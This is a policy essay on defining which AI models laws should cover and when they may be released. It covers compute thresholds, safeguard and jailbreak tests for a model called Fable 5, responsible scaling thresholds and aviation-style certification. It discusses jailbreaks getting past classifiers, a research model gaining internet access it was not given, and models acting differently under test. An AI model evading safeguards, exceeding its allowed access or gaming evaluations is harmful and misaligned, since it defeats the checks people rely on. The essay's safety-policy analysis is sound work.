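In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a company has the 400-billion-parameter model generate 5 trillion tokens and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations and the training takes 6 × 10²³. Under the Commission's guidelines, both count towards the small model's total, but the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to build the large model do not. The total is therefore 4.6 × 10²⁴, less than half the EU's higher threshold. If the company publishes the text, the operations used to generate it don't count either.

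The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost over $5 million in computing, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. Legislators later removed the clause on distillation. CSIS thinks they realized that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which the clause would miss.

Developers also keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so a dangerous model may need less computation each year. Meanwhile, bigger budgets push ordinary models over the same threshold. The EU faced this second problem first. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported for MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵, and the Commission had not committed to changing the number, although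 it can do so without new legislation (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

Training totals also leave out computation at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering and does better with more time. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10²⁶ training operations. A customer can also run a hundred copies of a small model in parallel without adding to its training total.

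It seems better to count only training compute, as an easy early warning, and accept that this will miss some models. Counting all the compute used after release as well would not help much, because a popular chatbot would exceed any threshold just by answering questions.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In their paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose looking first at the company to decide what a rule covers. Their sample rule covers a developer that spent over $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year, though the figure is illustrative. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper.

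They argue that frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs in how quickly products can change. A drug stays much the same for years, so regulators can approve it as a product, whereas a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The list of companies that spend billions on frontier AI changes slowly, and a legislator can follow that list more easily than the latest training method.

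They also point to dangers that a duty on the company can cover but that no test of a single model would find. A company might let a foreign government steal a training technique, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models whose risk comes from using them together, such as a capable agent that knows little biology and a weak model that has dangerous biological data.

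A spending threshold also exempts start-ups. A large developer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one. They also expect this to be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. SB 53 already combines the revenue of affiliates.

They concede that they have no very good answer to a second objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. They suggest a separate regime for those companies if there are few of them, and investment in defenses if there are many. A company-based rule would also miss a small firm that takes someone else's published weights and retrains them to write malware.

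Coverage also depends on how a law measures a developer's size. Revenue is easy to check, but a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale has none, so under the three state laws it would owe only the basic duties, however powerful its model. A company that grows very fast also counts as small until the next calendar year. New York's original test was whether a developer had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. That test would have covered the laboratory, but New York replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Anthropic's proposal would also cover the laboratory because it accepts either revenue or research spending, though outsiders will have trouble checking how a private company classifies its research.

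Company size is a good basis for assigning ongoing duties, such as protecting model weights from theft and reporting on internal use, because those duties concern the whole organization, but it doesn't determine which releases need a review. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals and whenever it makes a major decision that is likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial marginal risk of severe harm. This avoids having to define a "new model", but someone still has to define "substantial", and developers close to a launch will want a numerical threshold.

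### Measured ability and designation

A test of what a model can do comes closest to measuring what worries legislators. But nobody can run it before training, and the result depends on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. Under the June executive order, the developer also cannot check on its own whether a model meets the NSA's threshold, because the threshold is classified.

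Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a law applies only to companies whose models show dangerous abilities, companies have a reason not to look for those abilities. A law can remove this incentive by basing the requirement to test on computation or spending, and any further duties on the test results.

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The provider cannot know in advance whether its model will be designated, but the AI Act lists the criteria in an annex, which makes designation much more predictable than an ad hoc decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, though that is a long wait at the 2026 pace of releases.

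Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP can also avoid coverage by showing that their model is not among the most advanced, but they must keep meeting the duties while the Commission considers the argument. They cannot cite their safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing a covered model's risk. A US rulebook should also exclude safeguards from decisions about coverage. If Anthropic had been able to argue that its classifiers took Fable 5 outside the rules, the dispute over their strength would have become a dispute about coverage, before anyone had tested them.

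### From the training run to the public

Duties for a covered model can begin at several stages. In the EU they begin before training. The provider should estimate the computation before the main run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations. New York's law will forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement has to list only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement does not amount to a license to train.

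Some rules also cover developers' internal use of their models. SB 53 makes large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. In the EU, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for internal research, but the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others.

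OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Rules that applied only at release would not have covered that incident, which is a reason to cover these early stages too. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

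OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. OpenAI both writes and judges these arguments, so the process is no substitute for outside review. But it shows that a leading developer can stop at fixed points without giving up frontier work, and a regulator could ask for a copy of the safety case at each one.

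The existing definitions differ most on access for trusted partners. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once any third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Testing by CAISI is therefore not deployment, but Anthropic probably did deploy Mythos 5 when it gave the model to companies for defensive security work. Anthropic's proposal requires a system card (a public report on a model's abilities and tests) only when a model becomes generally available. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, would not have needed one, although Anthropic's six-monthly risk report would have had to cover it.

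Giving a few dozen vetted partners access to a model is less risky than releasing it to the public, so a lighter review makes sense. Giving them access should still count as a release, because a partner can leak it, as the White House feared with Mythos.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, it could not have taken the model offline in June or brought it back with a better classifier. People who download a model can copy it, run it without the developer's classifiers and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

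The leaked White House framework exempts models with downloadable weights for now. The EU is stricter: it relieves open-source providers of some basic duties, but not if the model is in the systemic-risk tier. Neither approach deals with the fact that the release is permanent. That calls for a separate clause, along these lines:

> A developer must not publish the weights of a covered model unless the model meets the release criterion with all removable safeguards off, both before and after testers use the listed amount of computing to retrain it for each listed misuse.

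The regulator would set the amount at what a serious criminal group could afford. The clause could also require some months of hosted access first, so that people can find unexpected problems while the developer can still withdraw the model.

Open weights let researchers inspect a model, hospitals run it without sending records to an outside company, and small firms build on it without asking permission. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little risk, so the release criterion should account for marginal risk. Developers abroad may also ignore the clause. That is a reason to set the threshold high, at abilities that no downloadable model yet has, but not to exempt every open model.

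### When an update needs another review

Companies change their models constantly, and a full review of every change would be unreasonable, so regulators have to decide which changes need one. Aviation regulators face the same question with modified aircraft designs. Existing AI rules take three approaches.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explained that in the EU, anything the original provider does after the main training run counts as work on the same model. The duty to assess risks therefore continues for the model's whole life. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than it takes to remove its safeguards.

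The three states require a new report for a "substantially modified" model and let each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. Anthropic proposes a new system card if a model is materially more capable in a listed area of risk than anything the company has deployed before, or if it has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model that was at least comparable. This is the best of the three approaches because it follows the danger, but "materially" needs a number. A rulebook could say:

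> The developer must resubmit a model if, compared with the last reviewed version, it scores more than five points higher on any listed test, has a weaker safeguard, or becomes available to a wider group of users.

The comparison has to be with the last version *reviewed*. If it were with the last version released, a developer could publish ten updates of four points each without ever needing another review. Testers should also give the model whatever tools customers will get, so that the score reflects the effect of any new tool.

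Under this clause, Anthropic would not have needed another review of Fable 5 when it added a stronger classifier in July. It would have needed one to offer the same model under the name Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Expanding access to GPT-5.6 from about 20 partners to the public would also have required a review, though reviewers could have reused the capability tests and examined only the safeguards.

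### Publishing the threshold and hiding the test

Export control offers a partial precedent for publishing a capability threshold while keeping the test secret. US rules have long listed encryption by key length, covering, for example, symmetric ciphers with keys of more than 56 bits. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set similar thresholds for AI chips sold to China. It restricted chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 for processing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

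Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link of 400 gigabytes per second. The department closed the gap a year later by dropping link speed from the formula. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which had about half the A100's score, until the government told the company in April 2025 that it needed a license for that chip too. Companies will design products to fit a published limit, and officials may still issue private instructions when they dislike the result.

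Designing a model to stay just below a threshold need not be a serious problem. A developer that makes its model worse at writing exploits to stay below a cyber threshold has done what the rule was meant to achieve, provided that the test measures the model's real ability. Keeping test items secret helps ensure that it does.

But the precedent applies only partly, because a manufacturer can read the key length or the chip's speed from its own designs, with no secret test involved. A developer who learns that the limit is 60% on an exam it has never seen knows very little about whether its model will exceed it. The regulator would have to publish a description of the test with sample tasks of similar difficulty, and score unfinished models within days of a developer's request.

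It could also publish the scores of models already on sale. A developer could then run its own tests on those models and its new one to estimate where the new model stands. The estimate would be very rough, given how differently GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a benchmark and on real browsers.

Keeping the number itself secret is harder to justify. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it dropped the rule in May before companies had to comply. The US government also published the encryption limits, even though they probably gave foreign governments a hint about which ciphers American intelligence could break.

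## Defining when a model is safe enough to release

The rules need a criterion for deciding whether a developer may release a model they cover. A regulator could limit what the model can do, accept any ability as long as the safeguards are strong enough, compare the model with what attackers already have, or ask the developer to show that the total risk is below a stated level. People who argue about a release often have different criteria in mind without noticing, which seems to be part of what went wrong in the calls about Fable 5.

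### Four clauses that a tester could apply

The drafts below all concern cyber misuse, and their numbers are illustrations. The simplest is a capability limit:

> A developer must not release a model that, with its safeguards off, can write working exploits for more than 20% of the software flaws in the regulator's current test set, for at most $1,000 per flaw.

A rule against releasing models above a capability limit requires only one measurement, of what the model can do without safeguards when given good tools and many attempts. Nobody has to predict what attackers will do or argue about classifiers, and the rule works just as well for models with downloadable weights. But it also denies the model to legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to patch its systems. It favors developers who are behind, since only the leaders reach the limit, and foreign developers outside the law's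 jurisdiction.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can't show which models have passed a capability limit beyond its hardest question.

A safeguard test lets stronger models through:

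> A developer may release a model above the capability limit if its safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to make it carry out the harmful tasks on the regulator's list, and if testers find no universal jailbreak in a total of 1,000 hours of work.

In 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the company's thresholds, or if they were above a threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

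A safeguard test favors companies that run models on their own servers and can pay for classifiers and testers. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Safeguards also have drawbacks for users. When a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the company had decided, for the time being, to divert most requests about biology and chemistry.

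A marginal-risk test makes a comparison:

> A developer may release a model if attackers using it, with its safeguards on, complete at most 10% more of the listed harmful tasks than equally skilled attackers using the best tools publicly available on 1 January of that year.

The regulator has to run a controlled experiment with people of known skill and keep a list of what is publicly available. The fixed comparison date keeps small increases from compounding within a year. If each model were compared with the latest one instead, each release could add another 10%, and after 17 releases, about a year's worth at the 2026 pace, attackers could be completing about five times as many tasks (1.1¹⁷ ≈ 5). The clause still favors followers, because the first company to reach a new level carries the whole burden of proof, while everyone else at that level passes once the date resets in January. One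 reckless release of weights anywhere in the world also makes the test easier for every company to pass.

Finally, a total-risk test puts the burden on a written argument:

A developer must not release a model until an outside reviewer has accepted a written argument that the release adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In the argument, the developer must break that probability into steps, give the evidence for each step and state what finding would overturn it.

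This is a quantitative safety case. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year seriously try to misuse a model, 5% of them get useful help despite the safeguards, and 1% of those go on to cause a billion dollars of damage that they could not have caused otherwise. The expected number of such events is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, a hundred times the limit of 0.001. Testers can estimate the 5%, but the 200 and the 1% are guesses. If each is ten times too high, the true figure is exactly at the limit.

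The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has roughly this structure, without the number. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, rests on eight numbered claims, from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to one about deliberately engineered misalignment, and ends with an overall assessment. The report is 186 pages long, so the format suits companies able to write at that length. It also suits models too unusual for any standard test. But a reviewer has to be able to reject the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the February edition's section on automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk.

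### Fable 5 under each clause

Fable 5 fails under the capability limit because it was the same model as Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 at launch as having the strongest cyber abilities in the world, and wrote that those abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. Any limit low enough to have kept Mythos Preview from the public in April would also have blocked Fable 5's release in June.

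Fable 5 probably passes the safeguard test. Anthropic invited outsiders to break the safeguards in a bug bounty, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Amazon's narrow jailbreak does not breach the clause, though it would breach a stricter one that forbade any jailbreak. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. This is the most worrying fact in the launch post, since another month of the institute's testing might have changed the verdict.

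Whether Fable 5 passes the marginal-risk test depends on disputed facts. Anthropic reported that weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, in which case the technique gave attackers nothing new and Fable 5 passes. Officials reportedly believed that the technique opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, in which case Fable 5 fails badly. The result also depends on which attackers the test considers. The White House reportedly feared Chinese access, and testing how much the model helps amateurs would not measure how much it helps a state's hackers.

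There was no argument about total risk to review. Anthropic's closest statement on 12 June was that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable" to those of models already in use, which is a claim about marginal risk. Its August report estimated both absolute and marginal risk, but Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it left cyber risk out of its core threat models. Because the clause puts the burden on the developer, it would have delayed Fable 5's release.

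| Clause | Fable 5 on 12 June | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | fails | a limit set above Mythos-level ability |
| Safeguard test | probably passes | a universal jailbreak, or a ban on narrow ones |
| Marginal-risk test | passes on Anthropic's facts, fails on the officials' | a few days of independent comparison |
| Total-risk test | not yet | an accepted argument that covers cyber risk |

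Both sides could therefore have been right under different clauses. A rulebook can prevent this by setting the order in which its clauses apply. The marginal-risk test comes first, and models that add no risk need no further tests. Models that do add risk go on to the safeguard test. The capability limit applies to downloadable weights, because anyone can remove their safeguards. The total-risk argument covers the remaining case, harms that testers cannot reproduce.

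### What blocking 99% of attempts is worth

The safeguard test will carry most of the load, and its 99% sounds more reassuring than it is. Let q be the share of attempts that get through. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01 and n = 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

| Share blocked | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
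|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Testers can use the same formula in reverse. If all n of their attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. For small q this gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 blocked attempts in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that less than 1% get through. Showing with the same confidence that a safeguard blocks 99.99% of attempts takes about 30,000 blocked attempts in a row.

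If each hour of Anthropic's bug bounty counts as one attempt to find a universal jailbreak, then after 1,000 hours without one, the upper bound on the chance of finding one is 3 in 1,000 per hour. At that rate, attackers who spent another 1,000 hours would have a 95% chance of finding one. They could reach that total quickly, since a model with 200 million users would get 2,000 hours of attempts if one user in 100,000 spent an hour trying.

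Real attempts are not independent, though, so repeated attempts can succeed more or less often than independence would imply. A jailbreak that works once usually works again for anyone who copies it. A classifier with q = 0.01 might miss a random 1% of all attempts, or it might stop everything except one style of prompt that 1% of the testers happened to use. Nobody can tell these cases apart on the day of the test, but if that style of prompt has spread online a week later, the second classifier is nearly useless. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their hundredth attempt is better than their first.

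Survey statisticians have a correction for clusters like these. If testers make n attempts in groups of m that share a technique, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 1,000 attempts made up of 20 techniques with 50 tries each, and let ρ be 0.5. They are worth about 39, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to nearly 8%.

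Layers of safeguards have the same weakness. Two classifiers that each miss 1% of attempts would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but a prompt strange enough to fool one may well fool the other. Multiplying the miss rates also fails to account for gaps that nobody knows about. A security blogger's reading of the August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had disclosed a classifier gap, relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, that went unnoticed for eleven months.

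However, an attacker can rarely make 100 attempts without interference. Anthropic keeps all traffic from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests, and it can cut off someone who is obviously probing the model. So for a model on the company's own servers, the 63% may be too high for a clumsy attacker and far too low for a patient one with many accounts.

### A pass mark in hours of effort

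A percentage is a poor pass mark because it depends on which prompts the testers chose. It can also put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and said in June that the jailbreaks reported by then had only got through blocks in that margin. If a regulator counted jailbreaks in every category a developer blocks, the developer could raise its score by trying to block less. The regulator therefore needs its own list of harmful tasks, and it should measure how many hours skilled people need to get the model to do one of them.

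A release standard also needs a way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. At the end of June, while working on a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. These are sensible criteria, but adding up the scores would be a mistake. On a scale of 0 to 3 for each point, the Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would get perhaps 0 for new ability, 1 for breadth, and 3 each for ease and discoverability, since it amounted to asking the model to fix some code. That totals 7 out of 12 for a jailbreak that, on those facts, helped nobody. If a jailbreak gives attackers no new ability, the other three scores shouldn't count. If it does, they should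 determine how urgently it needs fixing.

With those changes, the safeguard clause might read:

> A developer may release a model above the capability limit if the model passes a jailbreak test and the developer passes a response drill. In the test, three teams of specialists spend 300 hours each trying to jailbreak the version that customers will use, without sharing methods. The model passes if they find no universal jailbreak and no narrow one that lets them complete a listed task they could not complete with the baseline tools. In the drill, the developer must show that it can block a newly reported jailbreak within seven days.

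Even after 900 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, the upper bound on the rate is about one per 300 hours. The clause therefore needs the drill, which assumes that someone will eventually get past the safeguards.

### What the laws demand

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets its own capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before deploying a model. The law sets no criterion for release, so a company that announced a very high tolerance for danger and kept to it would comply. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

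The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Two details of the definition would have mattered for Fable 5. First, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal launches personally, using an exploit from the model, probably doesn't count. Second, the definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. Anthropic's point that GPT-5.5 could do the same would therefore not have met that exception.

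California's legislators chose this approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, and gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. The paper adds that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

New York came closer to setting a criterion for release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This principle was broad, but a regulator could have used it to refuse a release. The amendments that brought the law close to California's removed the ban, and the final version relies on the company's framework.

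The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. Its signatories promise to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, based on what their models can do. They also promise to allow a safety margin and to release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company still chooses its tiers and decides what is acceptable, but it has to justify its choices to the European Commission, which has the power under the AI Act to order a provider to restrict or recall a model. The Code also lets a model skip some of the outside evaluation if it is similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer.

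In all three places, then, the number that determines whether a model can be released is in a document that the company wrote and can change. Anthropic's (2026) version history shows that its Responsible Scaling Policy went through four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and another followed in July. The May version changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite from inside the company, acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. The changes may all have been improvements, but a regulator who relies on the policy still has to check which version was in force at the time.

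### One threshold, four wordings

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much a standard depends on its wording. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose track of it. In the February version of its policy, the threshold was compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI abilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in abilities.

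*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the two ways to meet the threshold that the policy offered by July. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, and for AI to plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

In August Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR had read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2, and that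 METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in its report on Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The two statements are consistent because the report covered a single model and the filing covered the company's whole research program.

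| Wording of the threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A model could replace all the company's researchers | not met; Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close |
| AI has doubled researchers' productivity | almost certainly met |
| Observed progress has doubled because of AI | just missed in July at 1.97; disputed by November |
| Observed or expected progress has doubled because of AI | met on 10 November |

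The judgment about productivity comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling its overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because new ideas get harder to find, she settles on about tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain. She also thought the company had crossed its actual threshold four days before the company said it had.

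The words "or expect" are justified, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is months old. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check what a developer expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and according to Zinner the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. A regulator could require developers to report and prepare when they expect to cross a threshold, but refuse a release only based on observed results that its own staff have seen.

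Meeting the threshold should also have consequences. After declaring it met, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy lists what the company plans to do once the threshold is met, including recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

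### The missing numbers for biology and loss of control

Many specialists object that nobody can defend a number for the worst risks. Testers can count exploits, but they can't run the experiment that would show whether a model helps someone start an epidemic, and there have been too few attacks to calculate a rate. Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5 beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without specific training for the task. Making this prediction is a step in designing gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wrote at the time that it was no longer certain blocking a narrow set of questions about bioweapons was enough.

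The risk of losing control of a model is even harder to estimate. No such catastrophe has happened, and models may behave differently when they recognize a test, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk assessment. On this view, a limit of one in 1,000 would only lead developers to adjust their guesses until they multiplied to a figure just under the limit.

One reply is that someone will decide whether to release the model anyway. When Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, outsiders couldn't tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Even a range as wide as one in 10,000 to one in 50 would have been more informative, because readers could then ask which step made it so wide. According to Pistillo, an early draft of the EU's Code similarly called for best-effort estimates of when a model might reach each tier of risk,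 expressed, for example, as ranges or probability distributions.

The other reply is that a regulator can set numerical standards for what it can observe. It can have novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, half with the model and half without, and limit the difference in their results. It can set a number of hours for jailbreak testing in biology, as it does for cyber misuse. Developers can read these standards in advance, and two testers can agree on whether a model meets them, although the standards don't establish the probability of a catastrophe.

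The objection does succeed against a numerical total-risk limit for these two dangers today. For biology, the capability, safeguard and marginal-risk clauses can do most of the work without one. For loss of control they can't, because safeguards against outside attackers say little about a model that misbehaves on its own. There the rulebook should ask for the structured argument, let an outside reviewer accept or reject it in words, and add a few tripwires that need no probability at all:

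> If a covered model gains access to a system that its operators had closed to it, the developer must not give the model to any new users until the reviewer accepts an explanation of how this happened and evidence that it cannot happen the same way again.

OpenAI went further than this of its own accord when it paused training in September.

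## What aviation shows: numerical targets and standards for new designs

Since the 1960s, aviation regulators have used a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failure that is too low for test flights to confirm. Their method may help with AI risks that nobody can measure directly. But it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, and an AI regulator could easily make the same mistake.

### From application to certificate

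Suppose a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a *type certificate*, which would approve the design of its new 180-seat airliner. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that an airplane with 20 or more seats must meet the strict rules in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The rules in force on the application date normally apply for five years, so a new rule in year three will probably not force a design change.

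The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on a *certification basis*, which lists every rule the design must meet, any exemptions, and any rules the FAA has written for this aircraft alone. Next, the manufacturer writes a certification plan that pairs each rule with a way of showing compliance, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), recommends agreeing on these methods early.

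If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues the type certificate, which normally lasts indefinitely. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the design. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures to the FAA, which keeps a central database of them. When the FAA finds a defect, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which orders operators to inspect, repair or replace something on aircraft already in service.

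AI rules could include a certification basis almost unchanged from aviation's. When a developer gives notice of a large training run, the developer and the regulator would sign a list of the tests, thresholds and safeguards for that model, valid for perhaps six months. If Fable 5 had had such a list, officials would have had to name an item the model had failed or say openly that they were adding one.

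### Where one in a billion comes from

Section 25.1309 of 14 CFR is the general safety rule for an airliner's systems. It covers *failure conditions*, meaning effects on the aircraft and the people in it, whichever part caused them. A catastrophic condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and each such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

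The number behind those words comes from the supersonic Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were at most 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

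10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982. Its guidance now sets a limit for each level of severity:

| Class | Worst effects | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | an overloaded crew, or a few people badly hurt or killed | about 10⁻⁷ |
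| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions was chosen for convenience. An airliner with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat them as accident-rate goals. It credits fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as the calculations.

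### Proving a number that nobody can test

A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This follows from the same 3/n formula that applies to blocked jailbreaks. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log that many hours.

Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the rest. They list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and assign each failure condition a class. For each serious condition they draw a *fault tree*, which works down from the condition to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. A second analysis works upwards from each part. They then add failure rates from laboratory tests and from similar parts in service.

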